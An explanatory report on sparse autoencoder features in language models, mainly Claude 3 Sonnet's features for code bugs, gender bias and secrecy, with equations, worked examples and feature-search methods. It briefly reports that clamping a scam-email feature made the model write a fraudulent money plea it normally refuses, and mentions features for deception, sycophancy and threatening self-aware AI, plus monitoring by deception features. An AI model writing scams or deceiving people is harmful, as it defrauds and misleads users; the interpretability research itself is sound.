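# Abstract Features in Language Models: Bugs in Code, Gender Bias in Professions and Keeping Secrets

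## Features and the sparse autoencoders that find them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger network into units called features. In a language model, many features respond to something a person can name. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, while others respond to abstract ideas, which can be expressed in almost any wording. In May 2024, Anthropic announced that it had extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Among the more abstract ones were a feature for bugs in code, one for gender bias in professions and one for secrecy.

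It is unclear whether a language model holds ideas like ours or whether its features only follow patterns of wording that happen to match our ideas. Anthropic favoured the first view in its announcement, describing the features as likely to be a "faithful part of how the model internally represents the world". Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) were more careful in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the technical paper behind the announcement. They had no agreed standard for what a correct set of features would be, and they warned against reading too much into the mere existence of features that bear on safety. The answer depends largely on what a feature is, which is defined arithmetically.

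### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back in. One part of a layer, called attention, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "she" can include information about the nurse in the previous sentence. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Each token's list is therefore a running total of everything the layers have computed for it, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token that could come next.

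You can picture the list as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Halfway through the model, the arrow for one token in a computer program might represent that the language is Python, that the line is inside a function and that a variable name looks wrong. The same few thousand numbers hold all of these facts, with no labels to show which number belongs to which fact.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

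Researchers use sparse autoencoders because individual neurons often don't correspond to single ideas, such as bugs or secrets. A neuron is a unit inside the MLP that outputs a single number. In the most famous example, from an image model, one neuron responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had a person rate the neurons of a one-layer language model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

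Reading the residual stream one number at a time is even less promising. If someone rotated all the arrows by the same angle and adjusted every layer to match, the model would write nearly the same text, yet every number would change. So there is little reason to expect the 500th number in the list to stand for anything in particular.

### Two assumptions behind the method

One of the two assumptions behind sparse autoencoders is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. The further a token's activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The vector is then a sum of different amounts of these directions, such as some of the "Python" direction and some of the "error" direction.

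According to the superposition hypothesis, a model also represents more concepts than its space has dimensions. A space has room for only as many directions at right angles to each other as it has dimensions, so 5,000 dimensions allow only 5,000 such directions. But if the directions need only be *almost* at right angles, the number that fit grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions. These directions interfere with each other, since anything that measures the arrow along one also picks up a little of the others. The interference stays low as long as few concepts are present at once, which is mostly true of text. A sentence about nurses, for example, has nothing to do with lithium, Margaret Thatcher or division by zero. Templeton and colleagues cite earlier work on very small networks by Elhage and colleagues, which showed that superposition occurs in at least some cases.

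If both assumptions hold, the task is to take many arrows, each the sum of a few unknown directions, and work out the directions. This is an old problem called dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field first took up to model how biological neurons encode natural images. The dictionary is the full set of directions. A sparse autoencoder learns an approximate dictionary using relatively little compute.

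Cammarata disputes the second assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, and argues that the field misread its own evidence. Cammarata helped find the circuit in an image model that first introduced the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a car detector seemed to be spread over unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. On a second look, no later neuron reads that combination. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons (counting their positive and negative sides separately) have one main job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then tested a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short description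 of a neuron, a second model could distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages in which the neuron fires from random text.

Cammarata, however, offers the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the 90% depends on what one counts as a single job. Tigges and colleagues also found some neurons that are polysemantic. In Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, Templeton and colleagues found that most features had no closely matching neuron. They compared a random sample of features with the neurons in all the earlier layers, and for 82% of the features, the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and then predict from the explanations when each would be active. Its predictions were significantly better for the features.

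The two sets of results are compatible. Neurons may be far more readable than people thought in 2023, and there may still be directions that no single neuron tracks. Garg (2026), with Kenny Peng and Jon Kleinberg, also found support for a fixed stock of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they report that dictionaries of very different sizes share many features, as one would expect if the features were already in the model. They tested two embedding models, which turn text into vectors but don't generate text. If Cammarata is right, Claude 3 Sonnet still has a direction that responds to bugs in code, but the case for calling it one of the model's basic units is weaker.

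### The equations

The residual stream at one token is a list of D numbers, **x**. Templeton and colleagues first rescale these lists so that their squared length is D on average. The autoencoder has F features, where F is much larger than D. Feature i has a list of D reading weights **e**ᵢ, a number cᵢ that acts as a threshold, and a list of D numbers **d**ᵢ that gives its direction.

The encoder computes how active each feature is:

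fᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + cᵢ)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. ReLU leaves a positive result unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so a feature is either inactive, at exactly zero, or active to some positive degree.

The decoder then rebuilds the residual stream from the active features:

**x̂** = **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

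Here **x̂** is the reconstruction, **b** is a list of D numbers that is the same for every token, and Σᵢ means the sum over all F features. Inactive features add zero to this sum.

Training adjusts all of these weights to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = average over **x** of [ ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖ ]

The double bars stand for the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with activation, and λ (lambda) sets its weight. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5. They call the product fᵢ(**x**) ‖**d**ᵢ‖ the "feature activation", and the term has that meaning in the rest of this account.

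The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and nothing in it refers to bugs, bias or secrets. Nobody specifies the concepts in advance. Someone labels each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. Experiments have found that many of these features make sense to people, but the equations do not guarantee it.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's residual stream has only two numbers, and at some token they are (3, 4). Let **b** be zero and let the dictionary hold three directions, each of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

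There are two neat ways to rebuild the activity. The first two features can do it together, with activations 3 and 4:

3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4)

Or the diagonal feature can do it alone, with activation 5:

5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

Both reconstructions are exact, so only the penalty differs. It is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so the single feature gives the lower loss. The three activations are the sides of a 3-4-5 right triangle, where the hypotenuse is shorter than the other two sides combined. Mixtures of all three features have penalties in between. Each unit of activation on the diagonal feature replaces 0.6 units on the first feature and 0.8 on the second, which lowers the penalty by 0.4λ, so the penalty is lowest when only the diagonal feature is active.

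For this to work, the encoder has to keep the first two features inactive, even though (3, 4) has a component along each of their directions. It can do this because a feature's reading weights can differ from its direction. With reading weights of (1, −0.75) and a threshold of zero, the first feature computes 3 − 3 = 0 on (3, 4) and stays inactive, but it is still active on (1, 0), as it should be.

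The example also shows why the penalty includes the factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖. Without it, the autoencoder could stretch the diagonal direction to (6, 8), use an activation of only 0.5, and get the same reconstruction with a tenth of the penalty. With the factor included, stretching doesn't reduce the penalty, because the new direction has length 10 and 0.5 × 10 is still 5.

As a side effect, the penalty makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate activations. If λ is 1, the loss is lowest at an activation of 4.5 instead of 5. The reconstruction is then (2.7, 3.6), the squared error is 0.25, and the total loss is 4.75 instead of 5. This underestimation is called shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believe that it significantly harms the performance of sparse autoencoders.

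Suppose (1, 0) represents nursing, (0, 1) represents women, and the diagonal represents talk of nursing as a women's profession. If the two topics occur together often enough for the dictionary to include the diagonal, the autoencoder will use one feature where a person might have named two, because one feature adds less to the loss. The loss does not measure whether the model's later layers treat the combination as one idea.

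### The three dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet

Claude 3 Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized model, released in March 2024. Templeton and colleagues studied the version customers were using, which had been trained as an assistant, and took activations from the residual stream at the middle layer. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP's set of neurons, so training a sparse autoencoder on it takes less compute. A model may also spread one feature over several layers, and the residual stream adds together the contributions of all the earlier layers. They chose the middle layer because they expected more abstract features there, away from both the input words and the specific word the model outputs.

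The autoencoder was trained on text similar to part of Sonnet's own training data. This text included no images and none of the conversations between a human and an assistant that Anthropic uses to turn a raw model into Claude. So when a feature responds in a chat, it is responding to a kind of text that the autoencoder was not trained on.

The team trained three autoencoders on this layer. The compute needed for a run grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, and the team used smaller trial runs to find the best way to divide a given amount of compute between the two. After training, it counted the "dead" features, which were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

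| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Left over (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A feature's name starts with the size of its dictionary. The code error feature (1M/1013764) and the secrecy feature (1M/268551) come from the smallest dictionary, and the gender bias feature (34M/24442848) comes from the largest.

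Anthropic has not published the width of Sonnet's residual stream, but OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, used 12,288 numbers per token. At that width, the smallest dictionary would have about 85 features per dimension and the largest about 2,700. Much of the 34M dictionary was wasted because a large share of its features were dead, and the team expected better training methods to reduce that share. Some of those features may just be very rare, since a feature for something that appears once in a billion tokens would probably look dead in a sample of ten million.

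In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the largest, that is fewer than one in 100,000. The autoencoders still explained at least 65% of the variance in the residual stream across tokens. This is a good result for so few features, but it leaves up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and we can't tell from the active features alone whether the missing part matters.

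### Clamping a feature

A feature that is active whenever a text mentions secrets might still have no effect on the model's output, because the later layers might not use that direction. To find out, Templeton and colleagues changed the activation of one feature while the model was running and observed the output. They call this form of steering clamping, and most of the experiments on the three features use it.

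1. Run the model up to the middle layer and take the residual stream **x** at a token.
2. Pass **x** through the autoencoder to get the feature activations and the reconstruction **x̂**.
3. Subtract to get the error, **x** − **x̂**, which is everything the features missed.
4. Set the chosen feature to a fixed value, leave all the other features as they were, and compute a new reconstruction.
5. Add the error from step 3, unchanged, to the new reconstruction.
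6. Put the result in place of **x** and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The procedure repeats at every token, both in the prompt and in the answer that the model goes on to write.

Step 5 adds the reconstruction error back, so the clamped feature is the only thing that changes. Without this step, the model would have lost up to 35% of the variance at that layer, and the team could not have told whether a change in its answer came from the feature or from that loss. Clamping feature i to a value v therefore amounts to adding (v − fᵢ(**x**)) **d**ᵢ to the residual stream, where **d**ᵢ has length 1.

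In the two-dimensional example with shrinkage, the diagonal feature has an activation of 4.5, the reconstruction is (2.7, 3.6) and the error is (0.3, 0.4). Clamping the feature to 10 changes the reconstruction to (6, 8), and the later layers receive this plus the error, which is (6.3, 8.4). The shortcut gives the same result, since (3, 4) + 5.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.3, 8.4).

Templeton and colleagues report clamped values as multiples of the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data. If that maximum was 5, the value of 10 above is "2×". Clamping a feature to zero switches it off. Clamping it to a negative value, which the encoder never produces, pushes the residual stream in the direction opposite to the feature's.

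Most of the team's experiments used values between −10× and 10×. At 10×, the Golden Gate Bridge feature led the model to describe itself as the bridge. At around 100×, the output usually broke down, for instance into one token repeated endlessly. The team typically had to go beyond a feature's range in real text to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature normally activates alongside several related ones, so it has to be very strong to have the same effect on its own.

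This limits what a clamping experiment can prove. If the model writes about secrets when the secrecy feature is clamped at 5×, then the later layers use that direction in a way that fits the label. But 5× is five times the feature's strongest activation in the training data, and the clamp applies to every token, whatever the text is about. The result therefore doesn't prove that the feature, at its normal strength, is what leads the model to keep a secret in ordinary use.

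The study dates from 2024, and by April 2026 sparse autoencoders had become a monitoring tool. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes training one on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model, then using features for concepts such as deception to flag training transcripts for review. The larger aim of decomposing a whole model has become less of a priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

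## What makes a feature abstract

Anthropic called the features for bugs, gender bias and secrets "more abstract" than those for cities, people, chemical elements, scientific fields and programming syntax. It did not define "abstract", but the examples suggest that a feature is abstract if the inputs that activate it share an idea but no word, name or format. If the inputs all share one of those, the feature may be responding only to that.

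The definition has to mention format because a feature can be active regardless of what the words mean and still not respond to an idea. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that are active at a particular position in a list, whatever the list contains. The texts that activate such a feature share a layout but may have no words in common.

### From a word to an idea

Sonnet has one feature for the word "alone" and another for the need or desire to be alone. The word feature (1M/594453) is active on the lyric "Home is when I'm alone with you", in which nobody wants solitude. The feature for the need to be alone (1M/22623) is active on "I just need space to think", which doesn't contain the word. Both are active on a short prompt in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to predict how he feels. The feature for the need to be alone was one of the two that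 did most to make the model favour "sad" over "happy". The word feature was among the most active on the prompt, but Templeton and colleagues found it less useful for explaining the prediction.

Even the feature for the need is partly tied to wording. Some of its strongest examples contain "alone", and most look like film dialogue.

Other features respond to a named entity, which is one particular person, place or thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is the best known of these, but it is not the only feature active on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The five most active features there, starting with the strongest, respond to:

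- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages, including Russian
- words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, including the German Königin-Luise-Brücke
- the names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

The features in this list don't divide clearly into words and ideas. The feature for the word "bridge" responds to more than a token, since the English and Russian words have no letters in common. The landmark feature responds to names, but Machu Picchu and Times Square are linked by the fact that people travel to see them, which you can't learn from either name. The transit infrastructure feature (1M/3) is active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and weakly active even on assembly instructions about which holes to use for which parts. These all seem to involve something like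 a way through.

Topics are harder to separate from ideas. The texts that activate Sonnet's immunology feature (1M/533737) needn't share any one word, but they draw on the same vocabulary, such as "antibody", "vaccine" and "infection". An idea like secrecy has much less vocabulary of its own and can come up in a text on any subject. This difference in vocabulary is probably the best way to tell topics from ideas, though it doesn't always work. Templeton and colleagues mapped the features whose directions lie closest to that of the immunology feature. Most concern diseases, organs or parts of the immune system, but a separate cluster concerns legal and social immunity. The map alone doesn't show whether those features are nearby because the word is the same or because a vaccinated child and a diplomat are both protected from something.

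### Two hard cases

The Golden Gate Bridge feature fits part of the definition very well. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In all six languages, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It is also active on a photograph of the bridge, although the team trained the autoencoder only on text. Some features are strongly active on almost any image, so the team discarded every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The bridge feature was the most active of those that remained.

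These inputs have no word, script or medium in common, but they are all about the same suspension bridge in California, which is a very concrete concept.

The word "abstract" can mean two things here. Templeton and colleagues call their features "highly abstract" partly because they respond across languages and images, as the bridge feature does. Anthropic's announcement groups the same feature with entities because its concept is a particular thing. This report calls a feature abstract only if it responds regardless of the input's form and the inputs share an idea rather than a thing you could photograph. The bridge feature meets only the first requirement.

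The addition feature (1M/697189) is a stricter test because it responds to what code does. A function is a block of code that a program can run by name, and the programmer can choose any name. Templeton and colleagues found that this feature is active on a function called "bar" when bar adds two numbers, but not when it multiplies them.

The researchers then made the addition harder to spot by writing a program with three functions: foo adds, goo multiplies, and bar passes its two numbers to one of the others. The last line runs bar on 1 and 2. In one version bar calls foo, and in the other it calls goo, so the programs differ by a single letter. The feature is active only on the version that adds. It can't be responding just to the name "bar" or to a plus sign, since both versions contain both. By the middle layer, the model must already have followed the call from bar to foo and identified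 what foo does.

The addition feature also affects Sonnet's answers. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2, and it correctly answered 2. When they clamped the feature to five times its maximum, Sonnet answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. On code that does add, the feature was among the ten with the strongest attribution, a fast estimate of how much each feature contributes to an output.

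So the feature seems to respond to an idea, the operation of addition. But all of these tests use code, so they don't show whether the feature would be active on a sentence about adding up a restaurant bill. If it isn't, the feature still depends partly on format, and "addition in code" would be the better label.

### Examples from other models

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) came out about two weeks after Anthropic's study and presented 16 million features that the company called "oft-interpretable". *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which controls the number of active features directly instead of penalising their activation. The Decoder's news article *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human-understandable concepts* lists features for human flaws, price increases, machine-learning training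 logs and algebraic rings (a mathematical structure). Judging by these labels, flaws and price increases are ideas, rings are a topic, and training logs are mostly a format. The Decoder also reported that many features were hard to understand or were active on unrelated text.

Developers have since released dictionaries that anyone can inspect. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of Gemma 3, and its announcement's example is a feature that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call the learned units "latents" in the release's technical paper. They reserve "features" for the concepts thought to make up the model's own representations, because a latent may not correspond to one of these concepts.

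The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for seven models in Alibaba's Qwen family. Two of its example features, one for the Chinese language and one for the style of classical Chinese, are nearly the opposite of abstract. When a model switched to Chinese partway through an English answer, the team found that the Chinese-language feature was highly active. Suppressing it kept the answer in English.

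Researchers can also use open dictionaries to check whether the bridge feature's success across languages is typical. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses 300 sentences and the largest Gemma 3 model to compare which features are active at the end of different versions of the same sentence. It measures overlap by dividing the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either.

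| What changes between the two sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic letters) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| Everything, including the meaning | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, yet their features overlap three times as much as those of unrelated sentences. The overlap reaches 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. This is good evidence that many features respond to meaning, although it concerns whole sets of features rather than individual ones.

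Karne then examined individual features that had content-related labels and were active on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. Halfway through the model, these features were inactive on 9% of English rewordings and 22% of Serbian translations, compared with 7% and 30% near the end. One feature labelled "political leaders" was active on a sentence about a leader in English, in Russian and in Serbian written in Latin letters, but not in Serbian written in Cyrillic. The two scripts convert into each other letter for letter, so the meaning can't have changed. Karne's explanation is that the model probably saw little Serbian Cyrillic in training. The gap between languages is somewhat exaggerated, because Karne selected features that were already active in English and Russian. A more general feature may also have represented the content where a specific one was inactive.

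The *Qwen-Scope* team found a similar pattern for toxic language. For each of 13 languages, the team identified the ten features most biased towards toxic text. These sets overlapped most between European languages and in the middle layers. The features the team found in English also detected toxic text well in Russian and French, but less well in Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly in Amharic. A feature that responded to toxicity itself would work equally well in every language, so abstractness in these models is a matter of degree. It depends partly on how often an idea appeared in a given form in the training data.

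### What "a feature for X" can mean

Knowing what activates a feature still doesn't tell us what the model does with it. People often say that a model has "a feature for" something, and the phrase covers at least four different claims. Take scam emails, for which Templeton and colleagues also found a feature in Sonnet (34M/15460472). "A feature for scam emails" could mean any of these:

- The feature is active on scam emails.
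- The feature is active on text about scam emails.
- The feature influences what the model writes about scams, including whether it writes one.
- The model is itself running a scam.

Sonnet's feature is active both on scam emails and on discussion of them. Its strongest examples include the opening of a typical scam email and a chat message about an email that "looks spammy". But a feature could respond to only one of the two. If it responded to urgent requests and large sums of money, it would be active on the emails but perhaps not on a police report about them. A feature that responded to words like "fraud" would be active on the report but might not be active on the emails, because scammers avoid such words.

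This matters for anyone who wants to use features to catch dangerous behaviour, because real cases rarely include a description of the danger. Templeton and colleagues found some encouraging signs. For example, their feature for security vulnerabilities responds to both discussions of vulnerabilities and vulnerable code. They hope that an autoencoder trained on enough discussion of a danger will also pick out real instances, though they call these observations very preliminary.

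Neither kind of response shows that the feature influences the output. In one experiment, Sonnet had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose ablation had the largest effect on the answer. The team calls this example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that the most active features are not always the most influential.

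Testing whether a feature influences the model's output requires intervening on the feature. Sonnet normally refuses to write an email asking someone to send money. When the team clamped the scam email feature to ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet wrote an urgent plea for $1,000,000. This is direct evidence that the feature can influence whether the model writes a scam. Other features' effects may not match the texts that activate them. Templeton and colleagues list such a mismatch as a way they could be misled, although they had not seen a case of it.

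Showing that a feature for X influences the output also falls far short of showing that the model itself does X. A model that writes a scam email because researchers have forced one of its features far above its normal range is not trying to defraud anyone. Anthropic presumes that in ordinary use this feature helps Claude recognise scam emails and warn people about them. Similarly, Anthropic says the presence of a feature for sycophantic praise means that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be.

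Templeton and colleagues caution that "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying" are different things. Training on many novels teaches a model about lies, so we should expect some of its features to respond to them. Clamping such a feature can show that the model is capable of lying. To find out whether it actually lies, researchers have to compare its output without any intervention with what it has reason to believe is true.

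The same caution applies to features that are active while the model talks about itself. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet questions such as "What's going on in your head?" and looked for features that were not active on a similar question about the weather. They found features for ghosts and souls, for machines that become self-aware and threaten humanity, and for people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. They warn that these findings do not imply that the model is conscious or has malicious goals. They point out that a feature for emotions might be active because the model is telling someone that it has no emotions.

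## How one feature is found among millions

Claude 3 Sonnet's three dictionaries contain nearly 16 million features that are not dead. Looking at each for ten seconds would take about five years without a break. Templeton and colleagues therefore searched for particular features, mostly by writing text about a concept and checking which features were active on it.

### One prompt

The team's main method was to give Sonnet a prompt about the concept, pick a token and rank the features by their activation at that token. The choice of token matters because attention carries information only forwards. In "Don't tell Anna", the residual stream at "Don't" holds nothing about Anna, so a feature that responds to the meaning of the whole sentence can activate only near the end.

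Looking at the most active features on a prompt often finds the feature for a named thing right away, as it did for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for abstract ideas are harder to find this way, because the most active features often respond to the prompt's punctuation, grammar or particular words.

The team also used single prompts to survey whole categories. It gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active features on the last token and had Sonnet describe each one. A person then decided whether any description singled out the concept. In the largest dictionary, the team found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all when asked. So a failed search doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

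### Automated labels

Ranking features produces a list of numbers, such as 1M/268551, which means nothing until someone finds out what each feature responds to. Language models now do most of this work:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record where the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues used two public collections, the Pile and Common Crawl. They kept the texts with the highest activations, plus random samples from evenly spaced bands between the maximum and zero.
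2. A language model reads some of these texts and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A language model then gets the description and a set of held-out texts, which played no part in writing it, and predicts how active the feature will be at each token.
4. The description's score depends on how closely the predictions match the real activations.

Testing on held-out texts helps catch descriptions that fit only the texts they were based on. Suppose a secrecy feature's strongest examples all came from spy films. A model might label the feature "espionage", which fits every example it was shown. The label would then predict no activity on a held-out text about a family hiding a diagnosis, but the feature would be active, so the label's score would fall. If the held-out texts also came from spy films, the wrong label would still score well.

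Average scores for a whole dictionary can mislead too. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that the usual average gives every feature equal weight, so an uninterpretable feature counts the same whether it is active on one token in ten or one in a million. They tried weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

Even imperfect labels speed up a search because they let a person skim a ranked list and open only the promising entries. Templeton and colleagues found that labels made every search method much more effective, and compared them to helpful variable names in a program.

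### Several prompts: a search for secrecy

To filter out features for grammar and stray words, the team kept only the features that were active on every prompt in a set about the concept and inactive on contrasting prompts.

The following search for a secrecy feature is invented, including the prompts, candidate features and results. It considers only features active on the final full stop, by which point the model has read the whole sentence. Sentences A to D involve secrecy, while E and F don't.

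- A: "Don't tell Anna about the party until Saturday."
- B: "The two firms kept their merger quiet for a year."
- C: "She met him only where nobody would recognise them."
- D: "The jurors' votes are never made public."
- E: "Please tell Anna about the party before Saturday."
- F: "Nobody in the office knew that the lift was broken."

Suppose that seven features are active on A.

| Invented feature | Result |
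|---|---|
| Parties and celebrations | Removed: inactive on B |
| Requests containing "don't" | Removed: inactive on B |
| Dates and lengths of time | Removed: inactive on C |
| Deceiving someone | Removed: inactive on D |
| Ends of sentences | Removed: active on E |
| People who lack a piece of information | Removed: active on F |
| Secrecy | Kept |

Sentences D and F are the most useful. In A, B and C, one person is keeping another from knowing something, so a feature for deception could be active on all three. In D, the jurors' secrecy deceives nobody, since everyone knows the rule. In F, people lack information that nobody is hiding from them. A searcher who left out D would end up with two features and might mistake the one for deception for the secrecy feature, because the filters remove only the alternatives that somebody thought to test.

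They can also remove the right feature. If the dictionary's secrecy feature responded to confidences between friends but not to rules about juries, it would drop out at D, and the searcher might wrongly conclude that the dictionary had no such feature.

Templeton and colleagues usually used only a handful of prompts to find a feature, though they sometimes had Claude write a varied set on a theme, such as AIs pretending to be good. One or two examples were enough to find each of the features for secrecy, code errors and gender bias.

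### Classifiers and neighbours

In a larger set of examples, even a good feature will be inactive on some, so requiring it to be active on all of them makes little sense. A linear classifier doesn't require this. It multiplies each feature's activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts that the concept is present if the total is high enough. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the examples' labels. The features with the largest weights are the best candidates.

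The team did this once, with a small dataset of secure and vulnerable code, and found the unsafe code feature (1M/570621). Candidates from such a search need checking on new text, because with a million features and far fewer examples, some features will separate the two groups by chance.

Once a searcher has one relevant feature, its direction can lead to others. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

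cos(**d**ᵢ, **d**ⱼ) = (**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ) / (‖**d**ᵢ‖ ‖**d**ⱼ‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two features with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier two-dimensional example have a similarity of 0.6.

The features closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. The method also works for ideas. The features around one for inner conflict (1M/284095) include some for balancing trade-offs, which are next to ones for opposing principles and legal conflict. Features for reluctance and guilt are in a separate region. Someone searching for features might not have thought to write prompts about all of these.

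### Attribution and the case of John

The methods described so far find features that respond to a concept, or features near those. Attribution finds features that affect what the model writes. It starts from two possible next tokens, such as "sad" and "happy". The model gives each token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The difference between the two logits measures how much the model favors "sad" over "happy".

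The attribution of feature i at one token is

aᵢ = fᵢ(**x**) (**g** · **d**ᵢ)

where **d**ᵢ has length 1 and **g** is the gradient, a list of D numbers. Each number in **g** is the rate at which the lead changes as the corresponding number in the residual stream rises. Suppose that a feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5, and that the gradient is (0.2, 0.1). Then **g** · **d**ᵢ is 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2, and the attribution is 5 × 0.2 = 1. Switching the feature off should reduce the lead of "sad" by about 1.

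This is only an estimate, because it assumes the lead keeps changing at the same rate as the feature's activation is reduced to zero. Ablation gives the true effect, but it requires a separate run of the model for every active feature at every token. A prompt of 15 tokens with 200 active features on each would take 3,000 runs. A single gradient calculation gives all 3,000 attributions.

Templeton and colleagues tried both on this prompt:

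*John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*

The same two features ranked highest by both attribution and ablation. One represents the need to be alone and is active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responds to sadness, crying and grief (1M/781220) and is active on "John feels", before any emotion appears in the text. By the middle layer, the model seems to have partly inferred John's mood, and the later layers still use what John said.

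Ranking features by activation would have missed the second of these, the sadness feature. Even without the features that respond only to the marker at the start of the text, it isn't in the top three. Features for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone" rank second and third.

The team ablated every active feature on this prompt and on the one about Kobe Bryant and the state capital. The effect of ablation had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with activation. In the Bryant example, the features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California were among the five with the largest effects on the answer, but they ranked 70th and 97th by activation.

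These figures come from only two prompts. On some others, attribution mostly found features for the words of the prompt or answer, with no interesting steps in between. The results also depend on which alternative token the researcher chooses. Still, the method can find features that a search by topic might miss. When someone asked Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the feature with the strongest attribution for the word "cannot" was a general one for harmful content, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft and violence.

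To look for a secrecy feature this way, you would need a prompt in which the next word depends on whether the speaker keeps a secret. An invented example is "Anna asked what we were planning for Saturday, and to protect the surprise I said", where the two choices are "nothing", which would keep the secret, and "a", which could begin an answer that reveals it.

### Directions from a few examples

If a researcher already has sentences with and without secrecy, there is a simpler way to get a direction, and it doesn't need an autoencoder. Average the residual stream over the sentences with secrecy, average it over the others, and subtract:

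**v** = mean of **x** with the concept − mean of **x** without it

Researchers can detect the concept by measuring how far the model's activations on new text extend along **v**, or steer the model by adding **v** to the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues tested such directions on seven concepts for which clamping a feature had worked. They built each direction from the same kind of short examples they had used to find the feature.

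For gender bias and agreement, the simple directions steered Sonnet about as well as the features did. The directions failed to steer it usefully for secrecy, code errors, sycophancy, self-improving AI and developing methamphetamine. The team also could not interpret any of the directions built this way from the texts that most activated them.

This is probably because two sentences differ in many ways at once. Sentences A and E differ in secrecy, but one also has "don't" where the other has "please", and "until" where the other has "before". With more pairs, these accidental differences partly cancel out. If they are independent, their size falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so 72 pairs would reduce them to about an eighth. The autoencoder has already learned from far more text than this, which gives features an advantage when examples are scarce.

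The comparison was small and favoured the features, because the team included only concepts for which feature steering had already worked. Each direction came from only a few examples, and the team adjusted its strength by hand and judged the outputs by eye. They acknowledged these limits, said other methods might do as well or better with more examples, and left a rigorous comparison to others.

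### Larger comparisons

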